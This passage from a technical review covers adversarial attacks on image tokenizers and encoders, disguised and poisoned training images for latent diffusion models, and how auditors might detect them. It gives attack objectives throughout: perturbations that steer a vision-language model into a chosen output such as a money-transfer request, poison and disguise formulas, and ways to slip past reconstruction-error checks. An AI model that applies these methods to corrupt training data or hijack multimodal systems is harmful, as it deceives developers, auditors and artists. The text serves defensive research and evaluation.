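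Rounding also hinders gradient attacks. A tiny change in h usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to get around this. Their attack uses the real rounding step in the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The simplest approximation treats the rounded value as equal to the original. They examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. With this and related techniques, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

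Even this shortcut can make a quantizer look safer than it is. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, passed attacked speech through audio tokenizers before giving it to a speech recogniser. When the attack ignored the tokenizer, the recogniser's word error rate fell from 38% to between 9% and 11%, and the tokenizers still seemed to protect it against an attack that used the shortcut. Prescott and colleagues then replaced the choice of the nearest code with a weighted average of all the codes, in which code k has a weight proportional to

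exp(−‖h − e_k‖²/τ).

They lowered τ during the attack so that the average gradually approached the nearest code. This attack caused many more errors and largely removed the advantage of the tokenizer settings that had looked safest.

The same caution applies to *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025), which used a quantizing autoencoder to clean poisoned training images for a classifier. This cut the success rates of two poisoning attacks from 44% each to 0% and 1.6%. Ordinary JPEG compression did almost as well, at 0% and 1.8%. The paper tested existing attacks, none of which was designed to survive the quantizer.

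### An attack on the values before rounding

In February 2026, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, avoided the rounding problem by attacking h directly. They looked for the perturbation δ that solves

max Σ_i ‖h_i(x + δ) − h_i(x)‖², subject to ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ b,

where i runs over the tokens and b is the perturbation budget. This is essentially the attack on continuous encoders from the previous section. The attacker needs the encoder's weights, but not the codebook, the correct label or the model that will use the tokens.

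They compared it with attacks that use the correct answers and have access to the whole system. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with a budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale, a quarter of what PhotoGuard used. FuseLIP matches pictures with text and takes TiTok's tokens as input. The question-answering system is a language model that takes tokens from another tokenizer, UniTok.

| Model and test set | No attack | Tokenizer-only attack | Full-access attack |
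|---|---|---|---|
| UniTok, ImageNet | 67.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| UniTok, Caltech101 | 85.7 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| UniTok, Imagenette | 99.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| FuseLIP, Imagenette | 93.6 | 37.6 | 0.0 |
| Question answering, VQAv2 | 73.2 | 38.1 | 8.5 |
| Question answering, OK-VQA | 59.6 | 24.9 | 0.8 |
| Question answering, GQA | 68.0 | 41.8 | 10.0 |

For classification with UniTok, an attacker with access to the tokenizer gains almost nothing from access to the rest of the system. That extra access helps much more against FuseLIP and in question answering. Even with a budget of 16, the tokenizer-only attack left accuracy on GQA at 37%. Some of the remaining accuracy in question answering may come from guessing, since a language model can answer some questions without seeing the picture.

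The numbers for retrieval, in which a model finds the right image from a picture and some text, come only from full-access attacks, which cut FuseLIP's accuracy on two test sets from about 70% to about 1%. For captioning, Bhagwatkar and colleagues give examples but no success rate. They altered a photograph of a train until its h values were close to those of a panda picture, and the language model described a panda in a zoo. With access to the language model as well, they could make it produce a sentence of their choice, such as a request to transfer money.

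Changing nearly all the tokens was not enough to make the attack succeed. With a budget of 4, even the attacks that failed to change FuseLIP's answer altered 125 or 126 of the 128 tokens on average.

### Training the tokenizer to resist

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also used their attack to train more robust tokenizers. At each training step, they attack a picture, then adjust the encoder so its output for the attacked picture is close to the original encoder's output for the clean one. The codebook and everything after it stay frozen, so developers can put the new encoder into an existing system without retraining the rest.

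They trained for one pass through ImageNet, without labels, and then tested the result with full-access attacks. With a training budget of 8, UniTok's average accuracy on the three classification sets rose from 0% to 50.1% under an attack with a budget of 4, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 84.1% to 77.8%. Average accuracy in question answering rose from 6.4% to 39.4% under attack but fell by about 8 percentage points on clean questions. Training against stronger attacks reduced clean accuracy further. With a training budget of 16, UniTok's clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.3% to 42.3%.

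Training the tokenizer and a classifier together with labels gave better protection on the classifier's own task. But when FuseLIP used this tokenizer, its clean accuracy on one retrieval set fell from 71.8% to 15.2%, compared with about 60% for tokenizers trained without labels.

These gains are large, but the classification tests all used the gradient shortcut that Prescott and colleagues found too weak for audio tokenizers. A stronger attack might lower the protected models' scores.

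### Medical images and path-dependent failures

Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) built on that work in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, asking whether the damage depends on what happens after tokenization. They examined two paths. On the reconstruction path, the decoder rebuilds the image and a classifier predicts a diagnosis from it. On the token path, a simple classifier takes the quantized values directly as input.

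The experiments used 256 images from each of three collections: chest X-rays with or without pneumonia, retinal photographs with or without diabetic eye disease that needs referral, and malignant or benign skin lesions. Two of the four tokenizers, UniTok and MedITok, share an architecture, but MedITok was trained on medical images. LlamaGen's VQ-16 has a single codebook, while FSQ has no learned codebook and rounds each number to fixed levels.

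The supervised attack uses the correct diagnosis and follows the gradient back through the classifier, decoder and tokenizer. The boundary attack uses only the tokenizer and pushes each h towards the nearest code boundary and past it. The table shows the results at a nominal budget of 2, averaged over the three collections. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 means the classifier gets every pair wrong.

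| Tokenizer | Path | AUC, no attack | Supervised attack | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-16 | Reconstruction | 0.945 | 0.005 | 0.901 |
| VQ-16 | Token | 0.863 | 0.762 | 0.836 |
| MedITok | Reconstruction | 0.954 | 0.000 | 0.923 |
| MedITok | Token | 0.919 | 0.744 | 0.239 |
| UniTok | Reconstruction | 0.946 | 0.000 | 0.921 |
| UniTok | Token | 0.907 | 0.764 | 0.721 |
| FSQ | Reconstruction | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.850 |
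| FSQ | Token | 0.855 | 0.780 | 0.769 |

Loughzali and colleagues call this pattern path-dependence. The supervised attack does severe damage on the reconstruction path and little on the token path, while the boundary attack does the reverse. At this budget, however, the reversal is large only for MedITok. The supervised attack's success on the reconstruction path is also unsurprising, because it was designed to fool the classifier at the end of that path. That classifier fails just as completely when attacked without a tokenizer. The results also don't show that the token path can withstand a supervised attack, because none of the attacks targeted the classifier on that path. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked classifiers that take tokens directly as input, accuracy fell to about 0%.

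#### Flipped tokens and distance moved

In a control experiment on the cause of the damage, Loughzali and colleagues changed the boundary attack so that it gained nothing from pushing a token further once it had flipped. On MedITok, the modified attack flipped 99.3% of tokens and the original flipped 98.6%, but the original moved h more than twice as far. The token path's AUC was 0.868 with the modified attack and 0.239 with the original.

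This helps settle whether rounding protects against an attack or amplifies its effect. A token that barely crosses a boundary gets a similar code and does little harm, while one that moves far gets a very different code. With thousands of codes, the quantizer acts much like a continuous encoder with slightly coarse output. FSQ fits this pattern less clearly, because both versions of the attack moved its values by similar amounts and did similar damage.

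The team then gave attacked images to LLaVA-Med, a medical question-answering model that uses MedITok. The attacks did not use the questions or the language model's gradients. The team counted only questions about the image type or body part that the model had answered correctly before the attack. With a budget of 2, the boundary attack flipped 98.7% of tokens, and 59% of answers stayed correct. With a budget of 8, only 1% of answers stayed correct. The modified attack also flipped every token at that budget, but 98% of answers stayed correct.

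The attack also changed LLaVA-Med's diagnoses. With a budget of 8, among images the model had previously judged correctly, it reported disease in all seven healthy retinas and called all six malignant lesions benign. But it kept reporting disease in seven of ten diseased retinas and kept calling eight of ten benign lesions benign. The attack therefore seems to have pushed the model towards one answer for each kind of image rather than reversing its diagnoses, though the samples are small and come from one model.

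#### Defences against an attacker who adapts

None of the six defences that Loughzali and colleagues tried protected both paths. Against the boundary attack with a budget of 8, adding random noise to the pixels raised MedITok's AUC on the token path from 0.104 to 0.828 but barely helped VQ-16 or FSQ. Retraining the decoder to produce realistic pictures from attacked codes raised MedITok's AUC on the reconstruction path from 0.697 to 0.869. This retraining can't help the token path, which doesn't use the decoder. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), which partly inspired the retraining, found that compression models with realistic reconstructions were harder to attack, even for an attacker who took the compression into account.

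Retraining mostly failed to protect the systems when Loughzali and colleagues attacked them using the gradient shortcut and the correct diagnoses. AUC on the reconstruction path fell from at least 0.858 to about zero whether the encoder, the decoder or both had been retrained, except with FSQ on two collections. They attribute the earlier gains to obstructed gradients. But the new attack also differed in its goal, which was to fool the classifier rather than move the tokens, so the test doesn't isolate the cause.

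The result is weak evidence against the training method of Bhagwatkar and colleagues, because Loughzali and colleagues used a different loss and retrained their encoders on only 128 images, compared with more than a million in ImageNet. Their main results for adaptive attacks also leave out pixel noise, which protected the token path best. An attacker can often counter random noise by averaging gradients over many samples of it, as Athalye and colleagues did with other randomised defences.

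Another of the six defences, which adds noise at the quantizer and takes a majority vote, can guarantee that small changes won't alter the answer, but not that the answer is right. With FSQ, it certified at least 98% of images in two collections while the classifier's accuracy was exactly 50%, no better than guessing.

### Evidence about image generation

Nearly all these results concern models that classify images or answer questions about them. LLaVA-Med generates text, not images. The closest evidence for image generation comes from encoding an attacked image and decoding it without a generator in between.

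In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' examples, attacks with budgets of 4 and 8 badly distorted TiTok's reconstructions, while the subjects remained recognisable with FlexTok, a third tokenizer. When they steered UniTok's h values towards those of a target picture, elements of the target appeared in the reconstruction. Loughzali and colleagues found that the boundary attack, with a budget of 8, cut the PSNR of MedITok's reconstructions of retinal photographs from 35.4 to 16.3 decibels.

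Tokens can flip even without an attacker, and decoders can tolerate many flipped tokens. Jovanović and colleagues decoded 1,000 generated token sequences into images and tokenized the images again. On average, only 66% of tokens matched the originals, and 31% did after strong JPEG compression. *A Watermark for Auto-Regressive Image Generation Models* (2025) relies on the observation that such errors usually replace a token with another from the same cluster of codes. *Image Tokenizer Needs Post-Training* (2025) proposes swapping tokens for near neighbours during training so that the decoder learns to handle a generator's mistakes. That should help with small errors, but it isn't a test against an attacker who moves h a long way.

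As with continuous encoders, the risk arises when a user supplies a picture to edit or continue. Bhagwatkar and colleagues expect people to use attacks like theirs to protect pictures from unwanted editing, as PhotoGuard does for latent diffusion models, but they didn't test this on an image editor.

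## Can images be hidden in training data behind the encoder, and can they be found?

People who check training data look at pixels, but a latent diffusion model learns from latents. An image could therefore pass the check and still teach the model a different picture hidden in its latent. Lu and colleagues provide the main evidence that such disguises can work, and they also propose ways to find them.

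### An attack first made for classifiers

The method goes back to Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. They wanted an image classifier to mislabel one chosen picture, without changing that picture or any training label. Suppose the chosen picture t shows a fish, and the attacker wants the classifier to call it a dog. The attacker starts from an ordinary photograph b of a dog and computes the poison

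p = argmin_x ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

Here f(x) is the list of features that the network computes just before its final layer, and β sets how closely the poison must resemble b. The poison still looks like a dog, so a careful person will correctly label it "dog". But its features are close to those of the fish, so a classifier trained to label the poison "dog" will probably label the fish "dog" too.

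Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a pretrained network, retraining only its last layer on 900 pictures of dogs, 900 of fish and one poison picture. They repeated the attack for each of 1,099 test pictures, and it worked every time. The classifier's overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, which its owner would not have noticed. The attack always worked partly because the last layer had more trainable weights (2,048) than training pictures (1,801), so it could fit every picture exactly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn that attackers shouldn't generally expect a 100% success rate.

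Training every layer made the attack much harder. The early layers changed during training until the poison's features were back among those of the other pictures in its class. Even with about 50 poisons and an additional watermarking step, the attack succeeded at most 60% of the time. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) explains that updating the network that computes the features removes the match, so the attack fails. The need for that network to stay fixed is a serious restriction for attacks on classifiers, but a latent diffusion model with a fixed encoder meets it by design.

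### How to make a disguise

Lu and colleagues replaced the classifier's features with the encoder's latent. They start from a harmless base image x_base and a hidden image x_hidden, and look for

x_disguise = argmin_x α V(x, x_base) + ‖E(x) − E(x_hidden)‖.

V measures visual difference by adding the absolute difference between pixels to a loss based on MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that compares structure at several scales. The second term is the distance between the two latents, and α sets the balance between the terms. The search starts at the base image and runs for up to 100,000 steps, stopping early if both distances fall below limits set for the task. The search has no perturbation budget, so a few pixels can change a lot as long as the whole picture stays close to the base.

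An image can be disguised without a label or caption, whereas Nightshade, which uses the same matching idea to break the link between a word and its picture, needs captioned images.

Disguising an image should be harder than poisoning a classifier. A classifier's features only have to separate classes, such as dogs and fish, so they can ignore most of the picture. A latent has to hold enough information for the decoder to rebuild the picture. For nearly all ordinary images x, the reconstruction D(E(x)) looks like x, so the attacker has to find a rare exception.

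When Lu and colleagues made α small, the hidden symbol was visible in the disguise. When they made it large, the disguise looked clean, but a model trained on it no longer learned the symbol. They also tried dropping the visual term and starting the search from an empty image or random noise, and the symbol was again visible. So the easiest way to match a latent is to reproduce the image it came from, and only the visual term prevents the search from doing that.

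### What models learned from disguises

In most of their tests, the team used textual inversion to learn a new word from the disguises. They used a latent diffusion model with 1.45 billion parameters, trained on LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images. The attack and the model used the same encoder. Each test used only disguises, usually three or four, to learn the word. The "copyrighted" pictures were stand-ins and may not have been under copyright.

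#### A letter, a painting and a style

In the easiest test, the hidden image was a photograph of a water bottle with the letter "A" added, and the base was the same photograph without the letter. The four disguises made from four such photographs looked like plain bottles, but after textual inversion, the prompt "a photo of" followed by the new word produced pictures with the "A".

The hidden content was three of Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* paintings. The base images were blurred copies of the same paintings with a simple line drawing of a house on top. Textual inversion recovered the sunflowers. The blurred backgrounds don't explain this, because training on the base images alone taught the model nothing about the paintings.

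To test hidden style, the researchers rendered three views, including the Taj Mahal, in the style of *The Starry Night*. The base images showed the same views in watercolour. A model trained on the disguises, which looked like watercolours, produced pictures in Van Gogh's style. Results were similar when the researchers replaced watercolour with Monet's style, and when they hid the style of the painter Cecily Brown.

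The evidence in all these tests is a set of example pictures. Lu and colleagues don't report how many generated images showed the hidden material, or how closely they resembled images from a model trained on the originals.

#### DreamBooth

The team also tried DreamBooth, which, unlike textual inversion, retrains the denoiser. They chose five pictures from the DreamBooth collection as the hidden images and used noisy versions of the same pictures as bases. After training on only the disguises, DreamBooth reproduced the hidden subjects, including a dog. Judging by six attempts, the fine-tuned model could still draw an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, so training on the disguises had not visibly damaged it.

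This is weaker evidence of concealment than the bottle test, because both a person and the model may still recognise the dog in a noisy photograph. The team doesn't report a DreamBooth run on the noisy bases alone, so we can't tell how much the model learned from the disguise rather than from what was left of the dog.

#### Disguises among ordinary pictures

An attacker who contributes to a large collection supplies only part of the training set. The test closest to this situation used CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. The researchers took 1,000 portraits as clean data, added a red "A" to five others, and made a disguised version of each of the five that hid the letter. They copied each disguised image 20 times, so the training set held 1,000 clean images and 100 disguised ones. They then continued training an existing portrait generator on this set. Three of the 20 portraits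 it generated afterwards showed the letter.

Celebrity portraits don't normally have a red "A" on them, so even three successes in 20 are unlikely to be due to chance. But that result is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%. The experiment also didn't include a model trained on the five portraits with the letter in plain view, so it is unclear how much, if at all, disguising the letter weakens the effect.

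The share of disguises was also high, at one in 11. Matching that share in a collection the size of LAION-400M would take about 40 million disguises. Large-scale training might need a much smaller share, since a model can memorise a picture that recurs often enough. Lu and colleagues leave open how many disguises would be needed. In this test, deleting exact duplicates would have reduced the 100 disguises to five among 1,005 images. An attacker could avoid that by making 20 different disguises of the same picture, but nobody has tested whether those work as well as copies.

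### Which images are hard to disguise

Lu and colleagues report that almost any base image can hide a symbol, but hiding content or style requires a carefully chosen one. This makes sense because in the symbol test the hidden image and the base were identical apart from the letter. When they tried to hide the *Sunflowers* behind a house on a plain white background, the model failed to learn the flowers. When they tried to hide the *Starry Night* style behind a random ImageNet photograph, the model learned part of the style but lost the structure of the hidden picture.

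Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the style test in an appendix to *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*. They took a view of Tübingen in the style of *The Starry Night*, with a watercolour version as the base, and blurred the base by increasing amounts before making each disguise. The more they blurred it, the less of Van Gogh's style the model learned. Once the blur filter's size setting passed 10, the model learned nothing useful. They also failed to hide a different picture in the same style, a glowing moon on a blue sky with a much simpler layout.

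It's hard to draw a general rule from these results. Blurring the base ruined the style disguises, yet the successful *Sunflowers* disguises had blurred backgrounds. Perhaps the base has to share either colours or structure with the hidden picture, and the blurred watercolour shared too little of both. But each finding rests on one or a few pictures, and neither team varied colour and structure separately.

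The main part of Xu and colleagues' work gives another reason to be wary of a few successful examples. They used a different poisoning method to run 900 attacks on a classifier. The average success rate was 79%, but 17% of the attacks worked in fewer than 40% of trials, while about 59% worked in every trial. They argue that researchers should report results for the hardest targets instead of an average over random ones. We don't have an average for disguises, because the published successes come from pictures that the researchers picked.

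#### Flipped images

Training software often alters pictures to get more use out of them. Textual inversion, for instance, flips each picture horizontally half the time. A disguise matches the hidden image's latent in one orientation, but the objective does not require the mirrored disguise to match the mirrored hidden image. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the simple symbol survived flipping, but the model struggled to learn hidden content.

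They fixed this by adding another term to the objective:

‖E(flip(x)) − E(flip(x_hidden))‖.

The resulting disguises worked better when flipped. The same approach could in principle cover cropping, resizing and JPEG compression, but each alteration adds a condition that the same pixels have to meet. The team tested only flips. This leaves an important gap in assessing the risk from disguised images scraped from the web, because many pipelines crop or resize images before encoding them.

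#### Knowing the encoder

The attacker must also know which encoder the victim will use. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) notes that the original attack on classifiers mainly assumed complete knowledge of the network that computes the features, and the disguise method makes the same assumption. Attackers can easily meet it when developers use a public encoder unchanged. But Lu and colleagues made and tested each disguise for a known encoder and didn't test any on another model. A disguise may not work on an encoder that produces incompatible latents, as Stable Diffusion XL's does compared with its predecessors'. A later section discusses whether a smoother encoder would also limit disguises.

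### Searching for a known image

Suppose an artist suspects that someone has hidden a particular painting in a training set. An auditor with the encoder can compute the painting's latent, compute the latent of every training image, and flag any image for which

‖E(x) − E(x_hidden)‖ ≤ γ.

Lu and colleagues suggest setting the limit γ to the latent distances at which their own disguises worked, between 0.26 and 0.35. The search adds little computation, because developers have to encode every training image anyway. It separated the disguises perfectly from ordinary images in all three tasks.

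The attacker can't easily avoid this search, because a disguise only works if its latent is close to the hidden image's. But the auditor needs the right hidden image, and the experiments were run as if the auditor had it. In the symbol test, the hidden image was a photograph of a bottle with an "A" on it. The symbol's owner would know the letter but not the photograph, and the latent of the letter alone would probably be far from the disguise's. In the style test, the hidden images were new pictures that the team had generated in Van Gogh's style, so an auditor searching with his actual paintings might find nothing.

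An attacker could also hide a mirrored or shifted copy of a painting. The search compares latents position by position, so it would probably miss such a copy unless the auditor also encoded mirrored and shifted versions. The search is therefore most useful for finding a complete, known work hidden unaltered.

### Decoding every image

When nobody knows what to look for, the autoencoder itself offers a test. The auditor passes each training image through the encoder and then the decoder. For an ordinary image, the result looks like the original. For a disguise, the latent is close to that of the hidden image, and so

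D(E(x_disguise)) ≈ D(E(x_hidden)) ≈ x_hidden.

The decoder thus rebuilds the picture the attacker tried to hide. In Lu and colleagues' examples, it revealed the letter, the sunflowers and the Van Gogh style.

To automate the test, they measured the reconstruction error V(D(E(x)), x) and flagged any image whose error reached a threshold. A simple inequality shows how large the error must be. Let R be the reconstruction of the disguise. For the pixel-difference part of V, which obeys the triangle inequality,

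V(R, x_disguise) ≥ V(x_hidden, x_base) − V(R, x_hidden) − V(x_disguise, x_base).

When the disguise works well, the last two terms are small because the reconstruction resembles the hidden image and the disguise resembles the base. The error must therefore be nearly as large as the difference between the hidden image and the base. This makes a disguise detectable when it hides a very different picture, but hiding a small letter on the same background changes the error only slightly.

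The results fit this reasoning. For each task, the team compared the disguises with their own base images and with 100 ordinary photographs from ImageNet, which had an average error of 0.0655.

| Hidden material | Disguises | Average error of disguises | Average error of bases | Threshold | Bases flagged | Ordinary images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 4 | 0.0856 | 0.0502 | 0.0703 | 1 of 4 | 42 of 100 |
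| Content | 3 | 0.1632 | 0.0256 | 0.1412 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 100 |
| Style | 3 | 0.2667 | 0.0551 | 0.2506 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 100 |

#### How far to trust the thresholds

The team set each threshold at the lowest error among the disguises for that task, so the test was bound to catch all of them, but it might miss a new one. If an attacker made a fifth symbol disguise in the same way, there would be a one in five chance that it had the lowest error of the five, and the auditor would then miss it. For a task with three disguises, the chance of missing a fourth would be one in four.

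Raising the threshold for symbols wouldn't solve the problem of false alarms. The team reports an AUC of 0.755 for symbol disguises against ordinary images, which means the disguise had the higher error in 302 of the 400 pairs. The best-hidden disguise accounts for 42 of the other 98 pairs, and the remaining three disguises account for 56, an average of nearly 19 each. An auditor willing to miss the best-hidden disguise would therefore still have to flag at least 19 of the 100 ordinary photographs to catch the other three.

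A real auditor also wouldn't know whether to look for a symbol, a painting or a style. To catch all three, the auditor would have to use the lowest threshold and accept its 42% false alarm rate.

#### What 42% means for a million images

In a collection of one million images, a 42% rate would produce about 420,000 false alarms. If 100 of the million were disguises and the test caught every one, only about one flagged image in 4,200 would be a disguise. Looking at each flagged image for five seconds would take about 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks.

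The content threshold would flag about 20,000 ordinary images per million. The style threshold flagged none of the 100 test photographs, but that result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3%, or 30,000 per million. A test of this size can't show whether the method is precise enough for a large collection.

Looking at the reconstructions would make the auditor's work more manageable. An image flagged by mistake usually decodes to a slightly worse copy of itself, while a disguised image decodes to a different picture. Software could compare each reconstruction with a library of protected works, or check whether an image classifier gives the original and its reconstruction different labels. Neither method has a published test on disguised images, and both might miss a small hidden symbol.

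#### Why ordinary images fail the test

Autoencoders reconstruct plain areas more accurately than fine detail. *AEROBLADE* (2024) found that reconstruction error rises with complexity in small patches of real photographs, using JPEG file size as a rough measure of complexity. A single threshold for reconstruction error will therefore tend to flag detailed photographs and miss disguises with plain backgrounds. An auditor could instead compare each image's error with the usual error for images of similar complexity. This would probably reduce false alarms, but nobody appears to have tried it on disguises.

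Protective perturbations would cause more false alarms. *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization* (2026) found that a VAE reconstructs protected images much less faithfully than clean ones, whichever protection method the owner had used. The test would probably flag the work of artists who had tried to keep their pictures out of AI models. A developer might welcome that, since it should leave those pictures out anyway.

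Someone could also cause false alarms on purpose. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, studied detectors that treat a low reconstruction error as a sign that a latent diffusion model made the picture. They perturbed generated images to raise the error, and with changes of 3 or 4 on the 0–255 scale, three such detectors did no better than guessing. An attacker could use the same technique to add thousands of harmless decoys to a training set and hide a few disguised images among them. The decoys would decode to damaged versions of themselves, so a person could still tell them from the disguised images by looking at the reconstructions, but would have to check every one.

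Demchenko and colleagues observe that the autoencoders of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 generally have lower reconstruction errors than older ones. This should help the auditor, because ordinary photographs would stay further below a given threshold. But disguises for these autoencoders might also have lower errors, and no one has published results on such disguises.

### Can a disguise pass the test?

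Lu and colleagues tried to beat their own test by adding the reconstruction error to the objective:

α [V(x, x_base) + V(D(E(x)), x)] + ‖E(x) − E(x_hidden)‖.

They tried this only on the symbol disguises. The new images passed inspection because each reconstruction looked like the disguise and showed no letter. But when the team trained on them with textual inversion, the model didn't learn the letter either.

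The requirements conflict because the new term penalizes latents that don't decode to a plain bottle, while the last term penalizes distance from a latent that decodes to a bottle with an "A". Both can be satisfied only if the decoder produces clearly different pictures from two nearby latents. Such pairs may exist, and a more thorough search could look for them. Even then, the generator's output goes through the same decoder, so a generator that learned to reproduce the disguise's latent exactly would produce a plain bottle. To reproduce the hidden picture, it would have to learn something that no single training image shows when decoded.

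One way to do that might be to spread the picture over several images. Lu and colleagues mention "chopping" a work into pieces and hiding each piece in a different image, but leave this to future work. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (2024) had already carried out a version of this without using the encoder. Its attack divides a copyrighted image into recognisable elements, paints a new scene around each one, and gives each scene a caption naming its element. A model trained on these scenes reassembles the original when a prompt mentions all the elements. The pieces are visible, but no single training image looks like a copy of the whole.

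Combining the two methods would make detection harder. A search for the latent of the complete work would find only partial matches, and decoding a training image would reveal only a fragment. But the combined method would work only for pictures that divide into parts, and nobody has shown that a model can reassemble disguised pieces.

#### Testing the trained model instead

An auditor could also examine the finished model instead of the training data. In *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy*, Man, Wei and Chen (2025) fine-tune two copies of a model, one to learn pictures similar to a suspect picture and the other to unlearn them. They then measure how much each copy's output differs from the original model's, and correct for differences that the fine-tuning causes on unrelated prompts. Large differences suggest that the original model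 had trained on the suspect picture. On four models, the average AUC was above 0.8.

This method needs neither the training set nor its captions, so in principle it works regardless of how the picture got into the training data. But Man and colleagues tested it on undisguised material, an AUC of 0.8 means many errors, and the auditor again has to know which picture to test for. It can't replace a check of the data, though it could support a suspicion raised by that check.

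### What disguises mean for "access" in US copyright law

Disguises matter legally because US plaintiffs often have to prove copying indirectly. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, publishes model jury instructions. Under its *17.1 Preliminary Instruction Copyright*, a plaintiff may prove copying with direct evidence, such as an admission, or, without it, by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar. The commentary in *17.17 Copying—Access and Substantial Similarity* cites decisions up to 2025 that still describe the test this way.

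*CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a debate between several vision-language models to judge whether a generated image is substantially similar to a protected one, but it explicitly leaves aside the question of access. For AI models, the natural way to show access is to find the work in the training data. Lu and colleagues cite *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a lawsuit by artists, which they say the court let proceed because a search website had found the artists' images in LAION-5B, a collection used to train Stable Diffusion. If the collection had held only disguises, a visual search for the originals would probably have found nothing.

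That would make access harder to prove, but it wouldn't mean there was none. The Ninth Circuit's *17.18 Copyright Infringement—Copying—Access Defined* defines access as a reasonable opportunity for the defendant, or whoever created the defendant's work, to view or copy the plaintiff's work. Whoever makes a disguise needs the hidden image to compute its latent, so they plainly had that opportunity. If the developer made the disguises, the existing definition seems to cover the case.

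The case is less clear if an outsider made the disguised images and the developer unknowingly collected them from the web. Lu and colleagues warn that the developer could then infringe by accident. It may never have held a visible copy of the work, even though its decoder could rebuild one from images in the training set.

#### The proposal of "acknowledgment"

To cover both situations, Lu and colleagues propose a broader notion than access, called acknowledgment. A training image acknowledges a copyrighted image if the two have similar latents, however different they look. An auditor could measure this with the latent search and confirm it by decoding the training image's latent. Lu and colleagues don't expect the idea to change decisions about fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, because they assume, without arguing for it, that reproducing a protected work isn't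 fair use anyway. They think a hidden copy matters because it undermines a claim that the model's output is original.

The proposal would give auditors something definite to measure, but latent similarity depends on the encoder, so the same image could count as acknowledging a painting in one model and not in another. The threshold is also a technical choice, and the published values come from a handful of disguises. Similar latents don't show intent either, so a court would still need to know who made the image and why. For example, some protective perturbations push many different pictures towards the latent of one target image. If someone held the copyright in that target, a painting that its own creator had protected might count as acknowledging another person's work.

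Acknowledgment would also do little against a developer who controls what the auditor sees. Such a developer could show the auditor a clean collection and train on a different one, which is much easier than disguising images. Disguises help a dishonest developer mainly when the auditor can confirm that the model was trained on the collection shown. An auditor with that much access could probably also obtain the encoder and decode the images.

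## Can poisoned training images act through the encoder?

A disguised image makes a model learn a hidden picture. Other poisoned images are meant to spoil what a model learns or plant a backdoor in it. The encoder may help them by turning an invisible change in the image into a large change in the latent, or hinder them by discarding the change before it reaches the denoiser.

### Nightshade

The simplest way to poison a text-to-image model is to give pictures the wrong captions, such as "a car" on a photograph of a cow, but anyone who looks at the pair will notice the mismatch. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that most existing backdoor attacks on these models have this weakness.

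Nightshade, a tool from 2024 meant to help artists deter unauthorised training on their work, moves the mismatch into the latent. It starts with a photograph x of a car, correctly captioned, and a picture x_cow of a cow. It then looks for a faint change δ that minimises

‖E(x + δ) − E(x_cow)‖.

A person still sees a car with a suitable caption, but the denoiser receives the word "car" paired with a latent close to that of a cow. After training on enough of these pairs, the model draws cows when prompted for cars.

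Nightshade's developers reported that 50 such images were very likely to make Stable Diffusion XL draw a cow whenever a prompt mentioned a car. Fifty images are enough partly because ordinary photographs of cars differ in their captions, composition and features, so their effects on the weights partly cancel out, while the poisoned images are built to push the weights in the same direction. The poisoned images also compete mainly with other pictures of cars, not with the whole training set.

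Nightshade is freely available, which has since turned out to be a weakness. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) used public protection tools to make poisoned images, then trained a model to recognise and remove the patterns these tools leave. The model detected 99.98% of Nightshade images without flagging any clean ones. At that rate, someone would have to submit about 250,000 poisoned images to get 50 past the filter. A new version of Nightshade might leave a different pattern, although a single LightShed model recognised several kinds of perturbation. The 2024 version is now little threat to a developer who screens training data this way.

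### Where poison acts in textual inversion

Protective perturbations can also stop a model from learning a new word, whereas Nightshade corrupts one it has already learned. In *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (July 2025) tested six of these perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5: PhotoGuard's encoder and diffusion attacks, AdvDM, a version of AdvDM by Xue and colleagues that needs less computation, and variants of both AdvDM versions that lower the denoiser's loss instead of raising it. Only PhotoGuard's encoder attack directly targets the latent, although AdvDM also moves it a long way.

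To see which parts of a picture influenced the new word, the researchers replaced its embedding with random ones from the model's vocabulary and recorded where the denoiser's prediction changed. The changes fell mostly on the object the word was supposed to describe when training used clean photographs, but spread across the whole picture when it used poisoned ones, especially at low and middle noise levels.

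#### Noise levels

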